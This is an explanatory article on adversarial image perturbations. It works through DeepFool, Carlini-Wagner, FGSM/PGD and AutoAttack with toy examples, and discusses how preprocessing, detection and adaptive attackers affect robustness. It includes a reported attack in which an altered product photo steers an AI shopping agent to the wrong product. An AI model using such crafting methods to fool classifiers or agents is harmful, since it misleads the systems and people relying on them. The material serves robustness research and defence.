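# Adversarial image perturbations: how easily they are seen, detected and removed by preprocessing

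## Adversarial images, decision boundaries and preprocessing

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. The adversarial perturbation is the difference between the original and the altered image. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering the effect in deep neural networks. Networks that labelled photographs very accurately changed their answers completely after alterations that people could hardly see. They often gave the wrong label with high confidence, and the same perturbation often fooled several networks.

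One simple defence is preprocessing, which means changing the image again before it reaches the classifier. A program can round the pixel values, compress the image as a JPEG, blur it, or use a generative model to try to reconstruct the clean image, a method called purification. How well these methods work depends on how the attacker made the perturbation, and even more on whether the attacker anticipated the preprocessing.

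### From pixels to a decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey pixel is one whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel is three such numbers, for red, green and blue. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. That list is a vector, or a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and an attack moves the point by changing the numbers.

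The classifier is a function that takes the point, returns a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the standard name "logits" for these raw scores. A last step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities.

An invented classifier with three grey pixels and two classes can show the geometry. Its score for "teapot" is 0.3 times the first pixel, and its score for "helmet" is 0.4 times the second pixel plus 8.4. The third pixel has no effect. The image (120, 64, 200) scores 36 for teapot and 34 for helmet, so it is classified as "teapot". Darkening the first pixel by 3 and brightening the second by 4 changes the scores to 35.1 and 35.6, which changes the classification to "helmet". The decision boundary, the set of inputs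 at which the classifier switches from one class to another, passes between the two images. In this example it is a flat plane where the two scores are equal. In a real network it is a complicated surface in a very large space and nobody can draw it, but an attacker only needs to know which direction leads to it from the current image.

The gradient gives that direction. The loss measures how badly the classifier does on an image with a known label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the common cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. These rates, one per pixel value, make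 up the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. In the toy example, with "teapot" as the true label, the gradient is negative for the first pixel, positive for the second and zero for the third, so the attacker darkens the first, brightens the second and leaves the third alone. For a real network, one run of backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all 150,528 entries.

Minimal-perturbation attacks, such as DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, search for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary. Fixed-step attacks, such as I-FGSM and PGD, change the image in steps of a set size, usually within a fixed limit on the total change.

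### Measuring the size of a change

Which perturbation is smallest depends on how size is measured. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The toy perturbation was (−3, +4, 0), so its L2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which is 4 here.

The two norms can rank the same two perturbations differently. The perturbation (−3, +3, +3) also changes the toy classifier's output to "helmet", though narrowly, by 35.2 to 35.1. Its L-infinity norm of 3 is smaller than the previous perturbation's, but its L2 norm of about 5.2 is larger. The gap between the two measures can be much wider in a full-sized image. Shifting every one of the 150,528 numbers by a single grey level gives an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 388.

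Papers also use different units, which makes perturbation sizes harder to compare. Many, including Carlini and Wagner's, scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 means eight grey levels. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) divides the L2 norm of the perturbation by that of the image. On that scale, the first toy perturbation is about 0.02, and several of the paper's main comparisons use attacks that average 0.06.

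An attack's budget, usually written as epsilon, is the largest perturbation norm it may use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe two common measures of a classifier's robustness: the worst loss an attacker can cause within a given budget, and the average distance from an image to the nearest misclassified one. These correspond roughly to the fixed-step and minimal-perturbation attacks. Neither measures what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

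### Four questions about one perturbation

The claims that a perturbation is invisible, fragile and easy to remove each need their own evidence, because a small norm does not establish any of them.

- **Can a person see it?** This depends on the picture and the viewer as well as the norm. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled a large image classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, at most one grey level per value, which nobody could spot by eye.
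- **Can software flag it?** A detector only has to decide whether an image is adversarial. It can be right about that without any idea of the correct label. Akhtar and Mian keep detectors apart from "rectifiers", which alter the image so that the classifier returns to its original prediction.
- **Does a small accidental change undo it?** Images get rounded, resized and re-saved all the time by people who have never heard of adversarial attacks. A perturbation that stops fooling the classifier after a small further change is fragile.
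- **Does a deliberate preprocessing step restore the right label?** This asks for more than an end to the attacker's answer, since the correct answer also has to come back.

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a teapot and a classifier now labels it "helmet". A person comparing the two copies sees no difference, but a program trained on the statistics of neighbouring pixels flags the altered one. The label stays "helmet" after a messaging app shrinks the image slightly. A heavy blur then changes the label to "bowl", which removes the attacker's label without restoring the correct one. Testing only whether the perturbation is visible, or only whether the "helmet" label goes away, would therefore be misleading.

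A perturbation can be visible and survive resizing and compression, and still be mostly removable by a purifier, at least when the attacker does not know about the purifier. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, attacked an AI agent that chooses a product from a rendered shop page. They altered one product photo by up to 64 grey levels, which people can see, although two annotators could still tell what the products were. An attack built to survive web handling sent the agent to the wrong product on 37 of 60 pages, and on 31 after a pipeline halved the photo's size, compressed it and enlarged it again. With a purifier in place, the agent chose correctly on 85% of the attacked pages.

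### What the attacker knows

If *h* is the classifier, *g* the preprocessing and *x′* the attacked image, the system returns *h*(*g*(*x′*)), the classifier's output for the preprocessed image.

An unaware attacker knows *h* completely, including its weights, but doesn't know about the preprocessing *g*, so it searches for an *x′* that makes *h*(*x′*) wrong. An adaptive attacker also knows *g* and searches for an *x′* that makes *h*(*g*(*x′*)) wrong. If *g* is a blur, the unaware attacker may use most of the perturbation budget on fine speckle that the blur removes. The adaptive attacker computes the gradient through the blur and uses the budget for broader changes that remain after blurring.

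Lin and colleagues cite a test from an earlier study, PRAC, in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both images and text, from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attackers included the compression step in optimising the perturbation, the success rate rose to 53.3%.

The usual vocabulary obscures this distinction. Guo and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses it for an attacker with only limited knowledge of the classifier, which is nearly the opposite. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already complained that papers use such words in several senses. "Adaptive" can also mislead, because an adaptive attack has to fit the particular defence under test. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises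 one purification paper for testing an improved defence only with the attack that had broken its predecessor.

Carlini and colleagues go further and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They call stopping such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum" and appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a replaceable secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, but shouldn't rely on hiding the method.

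This seems right for claims about security, but tests with unaware attackers can also show what ordinary handling does to a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone, and found that the classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong. They had made no particular effort to help the images survive, and they presented the result simply as an observation. It is a mistake to treat such a result, whether or not the perturbation survives, as a forecast of what a determined attacker could do.

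### Counting successes and repairs

Guo and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. Akhtar and Mian call this the fooling rate. Some researchers count only images that the classifier originally got right, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts the attacker's chosen label. In *MANI-Pure* (2025), an undefended classifier for small photographs in ten classes had an accuracy of 96.48% on clean images and zero under attack.

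Kurakin and colleagues measure how often preprocessing repairs adversarial images with what they call the destruction rate. Of the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, this is the share that it labels correctly again after preprocessing. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, an attack turns 80 of those wrong, and compression corrects 60 of the 80, the destruction rate is 75%. An image whose label changes but is still wrong does not count as repaired.

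This measure counts only successfully attacked images, so it misses any harm that the preprocessing does to unattacked ones. A program that replaced every input with the same clear photograph of a teapot would restore the label of every attacked teapot, but it would also cause unattacked images of other objects to be labelled as teapots. Evaluating preprocessing therefore also requires clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly with the preprocessing in place.

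Preprocessing often lowers accuracy on clean images. The network that Guo and colleagues attacked was right on 76% of clean images without preprocessing. When they trained versions of it to work with cropping, smoothing or a patchwork reconstruction of the image, clean accuracy was between 65% and 70%. Stronger preprocessing tends to lower clean accuracy more. In *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (2019), heavier JPEG compression at first recovered many attacked images with only a slight rise in errors on normal ones, but a large increase in compression raised those errors further. In *PurSAMERE* (2026), increasing a purifier's strength raised accuracy under attack from 48% to 69% but lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 86%.

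Accuracy under attack, or "robust accuracy", also tends to be measured on fewer images than clean accuracy. Adaptive attacks take a lot of computing, so *NADD* (2026) measures clean accuracy on whole test sets but robust accuracy on 512 randomly chosen images. With 512 images and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a lead of one or two points over a rival defence may well be noise.

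Whether a loss of clean accuracy is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. If 100 of 100,000 images carry a successful attack, preprocessing that restores 75 of them but lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 85% would add about 5,000 mistakes. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that any drop in clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very rare and errors under attack do little harm. A drop may be acceptable for a filter that people constantly attack for profit. Detectors that reject suspicious images also turn away some clean ones, and Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how the share of clean images rejected changes with the detector's threshold.

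## How the two kinds of attack work

Minimal-perturbation attacks and fixed-step attacks solve different optimisation problems. A minimal-perturbation attack on an image *x* looks for the perturbation *δ* with the smallest norm ‖*δ*‖ that makes the classifier give *x* + *δ* a different label. A fixed-step attack tries to maximise the loss on *x* + *δ* while keeping ‖*δ*‖ within the budget ε. Both must keep every pixel value in the valid range.

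In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of attacks from the two families, which they call "MinNorm" and "FixedBudget". They regard the minimal problem as harder. Gradient descent cannot directly handle the requirement that the label change, because a yes-or-no condition has no useful gradient. The minimal attacks below differ mainly in how they get around this.

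We can work through both kinds of attack by hand using a classifier with only two inputs. Let *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5, where a positive value means "teapot" and a negative value means "helmet". The decision boundary is the line where *f* = 0. Each attack starts at the point (3, 4), where *f* = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The units are arbitrary, and the example ignores the limits on pixel values.

### DeepFool

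DeepFool starts from the case in which the answer is exact. A linear classifier has the form *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, and its gradient is the same list of weights, *w*, everywhere. The boundary is flat and *w* is perpendicular to it. A move of length *t* directly against *w* lowers *f* by *t*‖*w*‖, and no other direction lowers it faster. To bring *f* down to zero, *t* therefore has to equal *f*(*x*)/‖*w*‖, which is the distance to the boundary. Written as a vector, the smallest perturbation in the L2 norm is

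*r* = −*f*(*x*) *w* / ‖*w*‖².

In the example, *w* = (3, 4) and ‖*w*‖ = 5, so the boundary is 20/5 = 4 away. The formula gives *r* = −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2). Adding *r* to the starting point gives (0.6, 0.8), where *f* is zero.

A neural network isn't linear, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats it as linear for one step at a time. The algorithm computes the gradient at the current image and uses it to build a linear approximation with the same value and slope as the network at that point. It then moves the image to the nearest point on the approximation's decision boundary, and repeats the process from there until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of these steps. For two classes, this is a form of Newton's method, a standard way of finding where a function equals zero.

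Newton's method can approach the boundary without ever crossing it. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*² − 4 for a single input *x* that starts at 5, the boundary is at 2. The first three projections land at 2.9, 2.14 and 2.005, all on the original side. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1 + η to overshoot slightly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used η = 0.02, which in this example increases the total move from about 3.00 to 3.06 and puts the point at 1.94, across the boundary.

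The same factor increases the move in the two-input example from 4 to 4.08. The attack ends at (0.552, 0.736), where *f* = −0.4, which is 0.4/5 = 0.08 past the boundary. The overshoot is a percentage of the whole perturbation, so an image that starts further from the boundary ends further beyond it.

With more than two classes, the current class has a boundary with each of its rivals. DeepFool estimates the distance to rival *k* as the gap between the two scores divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients:

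|*f*ₖ − *f*_current| / ‖∇*f*ₖ − ∇*f*_current‖.

DeepFool computes this distance for every rival class at every step and moves towards the closest boundary, which may not be the one with the runner-up. Suppose "helmet" scores 6 points below "teapot" and one unit of movement closes the gap by 2, so its boundary is 3 units away. If "bowl" scores 10 points below "teapot" but one unit closes the gap by 5, its boundary is only 2 units away, and DeepFool moves towards "bowl".

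The algorithm is greedy: each step moves toward the boundary that appears nearest from the current point, without checking whether another route would be shorter. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, although they found the results very small in practice. The distance DeepFool returns is therefore an upper bound on the true distance, as is the distance returned by any attack of this kind on a real network. Carlini and Wagner later found smaller L2 perturbations than DeepFool's on all three datasets they tried.

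### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Carlini and Wagner replace the yes-or-no condition with a number that gradient descent can reduce. Let *Z*ᵢ be the logit, or raw score, of class *i*, and let *t* be the class that the attacker wants. They define

*m*(*x′*) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ *Z*(*x′*)ᵢ − *Z*(*x′*)ₜ , −κ ).

The first part is the amount by which the target class trails the best of the others. It is positive while the attack is failing and negative once the target class leads. The L2 attack then minimises

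‖*δ*‖² + *c* · *m*(*x* + *δ*),

where the constant *c* sets how much the label counts against the size of the perturbation.

The confidence margin κ stops *m* from falling below −κ. Once the target class leads by κ, the attack can only reduce the size term. With κ = 0 the best solution lies at the boundary, and a larger κ moves it further into the target class. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero for their main attacks and raised it to make adversarial images that would also fool a second network.

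Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) give the untargeted version in their paper on *SHIELD*, a defence that uses JPEG compression. This version replaces the first part of *m* with the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so any wrong label counts as a success. They also tested with κ = 0, saying that larger values needed too much computing.

The two-input classifier shows how *c* and κ work together. Here *f* is the lead of "teapot" over "helmet", and the attack moves a distance *t* straight towards the boundary. With κ = 0, it minimises *t*² + *c* · max(20 − 5*t*, 0). If *c* = 1, the minimum is at *t* = 2.5, where *f* is still 7.5. The attack fails because moving further would add more to the size term than it would remove from the label term. At *c* = 1.6, the minimum reaches the boundary at *t* = 4. With κ = 8, the attack has to continue until *f* = −8, which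 requires a *c* of at least 2.24. The image then moves 5.6 in total and ends 1.6 past the boundary.

Kappa is a difference in scores, whereas depth past the boundary is a distance in the space of images. For a linear classifier the depth is κ/‖*w*‖, which is 8/5 here. The same κ can therefore correspond to very different depths in different networks. Carlini and Wagner found that defensive distillation, a training method they showed to be ineffective, raised the average total size of a network's logits from 5.8 to 482. A lead of 10 points would be large in the original network but trivial in the distilled one.

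Most of the work goes into finding a good *c*. The image stays unchanged if *c* is too small, while too large a value means the early gradient steps mostly alter the label and do little to keep the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest *c* that succeeds and look for it with a modified binary search. In their tests, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they could find for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. When they compared versions of the objective, they ran 20 rounds of the search over *c*, with 10,000 gradient steps for each value. Their attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones for the L2 and L-infinity norms.

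Using logits also matters. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of *m*, and the best found perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, which used cross-entropy loss. They attribute this to the logits changing almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial one, while the probabilities hardly change at first and then change abruptly. An attack that uses probabilities needs a very large *c* to make progress at first, but soon afterwards the same *c* leaves the size term with little effect.

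The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by searching over an unrestricted variable *v* and setting each value of the attacked image to ½(tanh(*v*) + 1). The L-infinity version also needs its own term for the size of the changes. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks that change while the next largest grows, then does the reverse, without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, which they lower by a tenth each time the attack keeps all changes below it.

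### Faster searches for the boundary

DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", avoids the search over *c*. It uses the gradient only for the direction of each step. It sets the length of the perturbation separately, shortening it after a success and lengthening it after a failure, so the attacked image moves back and forth across the boundary. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports L2 perturbations comparable to the best at the time, in far fewer iterations.

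FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack of Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, is closer to DeepFool. Both project onto a flat approximation of the boundary, but FAB repeatedly pulls the result back towards the original image. It also keeps searching for a shorter perturbation after the first success, whereas DeepFool stops there.

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two minimal attacks that use only the classifier's predicted label, not its gradient. The Boundary Attack starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it along the decision boundary towards the original, keeping it misclassified. HopSkipJump does this more efficiently by sampling points near the boundary to estimate its orientation and using binary search to get close to it. Both attacks start on the misclassified side of the boundary, whereas DeepFool starts on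 the correctly classified side, but all three finish near the boundary.

### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The fixed-step attacks descend from the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes a single step:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*)).

Here *J* is the loss and *y* is the true label. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε. An attacker can aim for a chosen class by using the loss for that class and subtracting the step.

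The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the L-infinity norm limits the change to each value to at most ε. If the loss were linear, the attacker would raise it most by moving every value the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, however small that value's effect. The loss would then rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Under a limit on the L2 norm, the best step follows the gradient itself, so each value changes in proportion to its effect on the loss.

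A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide a little further away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the step with a smaller size α. Their attack goes by the names I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM, and BIM, for basic iterative method. It starts from *x*₀ = *x* and computes

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = clip( *x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇*J*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)) ),

where "clip" moves any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to that limit. Step size and budget are thus separate settings. Ten steps of one grey level under a budget of four can change direction several times, but they can never leave any pixel value more than four levels from where it began.

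Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) calls it a simple refinement of FGSM. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, so an attacker can run it several times and keep a perturbation that works. After each step, it projects the perturbation back into the permitted region. For the L-infinity norm, projection is the same clipping as in I-FGSM. For the L2 norm, the attack multiplies any perturbation longer than ε by ε/‖*δ*‖, which shortens it to length ε without changing its direction.

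Notation and terminology vary enough between papers to cause mistakes. Das and colleagues print the I-FGSM update with ε where others write α, so in their formula ε is the size of one step. Anyone comparing settings across papers therefore has to check what ε limits. Carlini and Wagner's formula clips the step, although their text describes clipping the result. They also use "projected gradient descent" for a method that clips values to the valid pixel range and has no perturbation budget.

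Each sign step of 0.5 on the two-input classifier lowers both inputs by 0.5, so *f* falls by 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5. After five steps *f* is 2.5 and the label is still "teapot". The sixth step reaches (0, 1), where *f* = −1, which is 1/5 = 0.2 past the boundary. If the attack continues to eight steps, it reaches (−1, 0), where *f* = −8, which is 1.6 past it.

The attack continues past step six because the cross-entropy loss keeps rising as the probability of the true class falls towards zero, and the objective does not penalise the perturbation's size within the budget. The eight steps just fit within a budget of 4. With a budget of 3, clipping would hold the point at (0, 1) from the sixth step onwards. With a budget of 2.5, every attack would fail, because the smallest L-infinity change that reaches this boundary is 20/7, or about 2.86.

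### Direction, norm and stopping rule

DeepFool and I-FGSM differ in three choices: the direction of each step, the norm that measures the perturbation's size, and the rule for when to stop. An attacker can change one of these without changing the others, so not every difference between the two comes from their being different kinds of attack.

DeepFool also has a version for the L-infinity norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that it moves every value by the same amount, |*f*|/‖*w*‖₁, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is the same direction as an FGSM step, but the step is just long enough to reach the boundary. In the example, it changes both inputs by 20/7, or by about 2.91 with the overshoot.

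| Attack on *f* = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5 from (3, 4) | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Depth past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0 |
| DeepFool L2, overshoot 0.02 | 4.08 | 3.26 | 0.08 |
| DeepFool L-infinity, overshoot 0.02 | 4.12 | 2.91 | 0.08 |
| Sign steps of 0.5, halting at the first misclassification | 4.24 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 8 | 5.60 | 4.48 | 1.60 |
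| Sign steps of 0.5, all eight | 5.66 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

In this example, the stopping rule explains nearly all the variation in how far past the boundary an attack ends. The two DeepFool runs end equally deep even though they go in different directions. The two runs of sign steps share a direction, but one ends eight times as deep as the other. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 8 ends as deep as the full run of sign steps, although it belongs to the minimal family. Depth matters because a small further change to the image can undo a perturbation that barely crosses the boundary. On a real network, direction also has some influence on depth, since the boundary curves and other classes may lie behind it.

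A description such as "I-FGSM with a budget of 4" doesn't specify how far past the decision boundary the images lie, because it omits whether the attack stops at the first misclassification. An attack that stops there passes the boundary by less than one step, and with a small step it ends about as near the boundary as DeepFool does. If the attack completes all its steps, it can end far inside the wrong class.

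The result also depends on which image the software returns. Cinà and colleagues point out that many implementations return the last image they computed, even when an earlier one in the same run was better. Their benchmark instead keeps the smallest successful perturbation. For the eight sign steps, returning the last image gives the point 1.6 past the boundary, while keeping the smallest successful perturbation gives the point 0.2 past it.

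A search over budgets also turns a fixed-budget attack into a minimal one. Cinà and colleagues start from a set budget, double it after a failure or halve it after a success until the threshold lies between two values, and then narrow that range by binary search. To compare iterative gradient sign fairly with their own attack, Carlini and Wagner reran it on each image with α fixed at 1/256 and kept the smallest ε that worked. *ABLE* (2025), a method for explaining a classifier's predictions, simply raises the budget in increments of, for example, 0.1 until the attack succeeds. A second attack then starts from the adversarial point and returns to the original class, which gives a pair of points with the boundary between them.

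The budget search has to run separately for each image to have this effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM at a single ε, the smallest that made a network misclassify 90% of the data. Because that ε had to be large enough for the harder images, it pushed the easiest images to attack well past the boundary. Some of the difference between the two attacks' perturbations must therefore come from the shared budget rather than the quality of the directions.

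Minimal attacks can also have a budget. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) runs DeepFool and then shrinks any perturbation that exceeds ε. With an L2 budget of 3, this would leave the example point 1 unit short of the boundary, still classified as a "teapot". The procedure correctly shows whether DeepFool succeeded within the budget, but the images whose perturbations it had to shrink are no longer adversarial.

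Guo and colleagues scaled up DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations. Das and colleagues declined to do so because it would violate what those attacks optimise. The example supports their objection on depth. Doubling its DeepFool perturbation gives a move of 8.16, which ends 4.16 past the boundary, deeper than any run in the table. A test on such images is still informative, but it tests a large perturbation in DeepFool's direction rather than one that stops where DeepFool does.

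### The attacks in current use

AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, is now the usual test of a classifier's robustness. They blamed the weakness of earlier evaluations mainly on fixed step sizes and too little variety among attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call AutoAttack the de facto standard, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, depends on it.

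AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size; one uses the cross-entropy loss and the other a ratio of differences between logits. The third is FAB, and the fourth is Square, which changes square patches at random and needs no gradients. AutoAttack therefore draws on both families, but it tests the classifier at a fixed budget, counting an image as a failure if any of the four attacks finds a misclassified version within ε. The images in an AutoAttack set can differ in depth.

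The amount of computation an attack uses depends on the classifier. In the L-infinity tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used about 190 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) per image against a network it fooled on every image, and nearly 6,700 against one that still classified two-thirds of the images correctly.

*AttackBench* is a broader test of how well individual attacks find small perturbations. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image and scored it against the smallest perturbation any tested attack had found, so a score of 100% would mean matching the best every time. They used five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and four for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

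For L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, DDN scored highest, at 92.9%. DeepFool scored 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another, among the worst results. This is partly due to its speed. The better of the two DeepFool versions finished in about 21 seconds, compared with 278 for DDN, and left most of its queries unused. DeepFool is still useful for reaching a nearby boundary quickly, but it is a poor way to measure how near that boundary is.

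APGD is built around a fixed budget, but with the search over budgets added, it matched DDN's L2 score on CIFAR-10. A variant that tries several target classes in turn ranked first for L-infinity on both datasets. BIM was also among the five best for L-infinity, but none of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size, so the term "fixed-step" now fits the older attacks in the family better than the strongest ones.

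Implementations of the same attack can also perform very differently. On ImageNet under the L2 norm, APGD scored 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two versions used different losses by default. They also found programming errors in several libraries, including a version of DeepFool that could crash on certain labels.

Scionis and colleagues merge the two families further with APGDmin, a minimal-perturbation attack built almost entirely from the parts of APGD, a fixed-budget attack. It keeps APGD's steps but changes the budget as it runs. It sets the first budget by estimating the distance to the boundary from the gradient, much as DeepFool does. It then shrinks the budget towards the smallest perturbation found so far after each success, and expands the budget after each failure. At intervals it halves the step size and restarts from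 the best adversarial image.

They combined APGDmin with other recent minimal attacks and tested the combinations on 13 classifiers that had not been used to choose them. With 12,000 queries per image and AutoAttack's usual L2 budgets, the L2 combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13. The L-infinity combination did so on only 5, though AutoAttack's average lead was 0.2 percentage points. The advantage of the newer attacks is thus fairly clear for L2 and doubtful for L-infinity at the usual budgets. The candidates for these combinations did not include DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack. DDN was a candidate, but the selection procedure left it out of the L2 combination.

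Research on preprocessing has often relied on the older attacks. Das and colleagues, for instance, tested JPEG compression against DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, FGSM and I-FGSM. The newer collections of attacks would not necessarily test such a defence better. Scionis and colleagues combined only attacks that need gradients, and they warn that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences with non-differentiable components. JPEG compression includes a non-differentiable rounding step, so an attacker who wants to account for it has to approximate it first.

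## Why stopping just past the boundary makes a perturbation fragile

A common explanation of why DeepFool perturbations, and Carlini-Wagner ones with κ = 0, fail so easily has three steps:

1. A minimal attack stops just past the decision boundary.
2. Preprocessing removes part of the perturbation, or adds a random change to the image.
3. The image therefore crosses back, and the original label returns.

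Minimal attacks stop just past the boundary, almost by construction. It follows readily that their perturbations are fragile if preprocessing removes part of them. If preprocessing adds a random change instead, concluding that they are fragile requires a further assumption about the shape of the boundary.

### Two measures of fragility

A precise definition of fragility must specify how the image is changed further and by how much. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) do this for random noise in *Persistent Classification*. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and call an image (γ, σ)-stable if the classifier keeps its label with probability at least γ. The image's γ-persistence is the largest σ such that the image is stable at every lower noise level. With γ = 0.7, the value they mostly use, an image with a persistence of 0.05 keeps its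 label at least 70% of the time whenever σ is below 0.05.

For preprocessing that removes the perturbation, the natural measure is the removal threshold, the smallest share of the perturbation that must be removed before the original label returns. Persistence, by contrast, falls with any change of label, even to another wrong one.

### How much of the perturbation has to go

In the two-input example, *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5 starts at 20, and the label changes when *f* falls below zero. Suppose the attack lowers *f* by Δ, and preprocessing then shrinks the whole perturbation by a fraction *s*. The image that reaches the classifier has *f* = 20 − (1 − *s*)Δ, so the label returns to "teapot" once *s* exceeds 1 − 20/Δ.

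| Attack | Total fall in *f* | Share to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 20 | any |
| DeepFool L2, overshoot 0.02 | 20.4 | 2.0% |
| Six sign steps | 21 | 4.8% |
| Eight sign steps | 28 | 28.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 8 | 28 | 28.6% |

For a linear classifier, DeepFool's threshold is the same for every image because the overshoot is a fixed percentage of the perturbation, but a Carlini-Wagner threshold depends on the image's initial lead. With κ = 8, an image that began with a lead of 80 would need only 8/88 of its perturbation removed, or about 9%, to return to the boundary.

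Fixed-step attacks on real networks can end much further past the boundary. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, ran PGD with a budget of eight grey levels on CIFAR-10 images, then followed the straight line from each original to its attacked copy. On average, the line crossed the boundary 43% of the way along. Preprocessing that shrank these perturbations evenly would have to remove about 57% of a typical one to bring the image back to the boundary, compared with 2% for DeepFool in the linear example.

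Real preprocessing doesn't shrink a perturbation evenly, and only the change it makes along the gradient affects the label. The six sign steps changed the image by (−3, −3). Undoing 0.34 of the change to the first input, a small part of the whole, restores "teapot". Adding (4, −3), a change longer than the perturbation itself, has no effect, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. We therefore can't predict whether the label will return from how much of the perturbation's norm a filter removes.

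Preprocessing also changes the original image. Blurring is a linear operation, so the blurred attacked image is the blurred original plus the blurred perturbation. If blurring cut the original's lead from 20 to 15, the DeepFool threshold would rise from 2.0% to 26.5%. If blurring alone caused the classifier to mislabel the original, removing the entire perturbation would not restore the correct label.

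In a nearly direct test of partial removal, Roth and colleagues kept each entry of a PGD perturbation with probability *q* and set the rest to zero. The classifier's accuracy fell steadily as *q* rose and more of the perturbation survived, which agrees with the linear picture.

### Random noise at a flat boundary

Now suppose that preprocessing leaves the perturbation alone and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value. The noise changes *f* by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖*w*‖, where *w* is the gradient. An image at depth *d* past a flat boundary has *f* = −*d*‖*w*‖, so its original label returns only if the noise raises *f* by more than *d*‖*w*‖. The probability of that is

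Φ(−*d*/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

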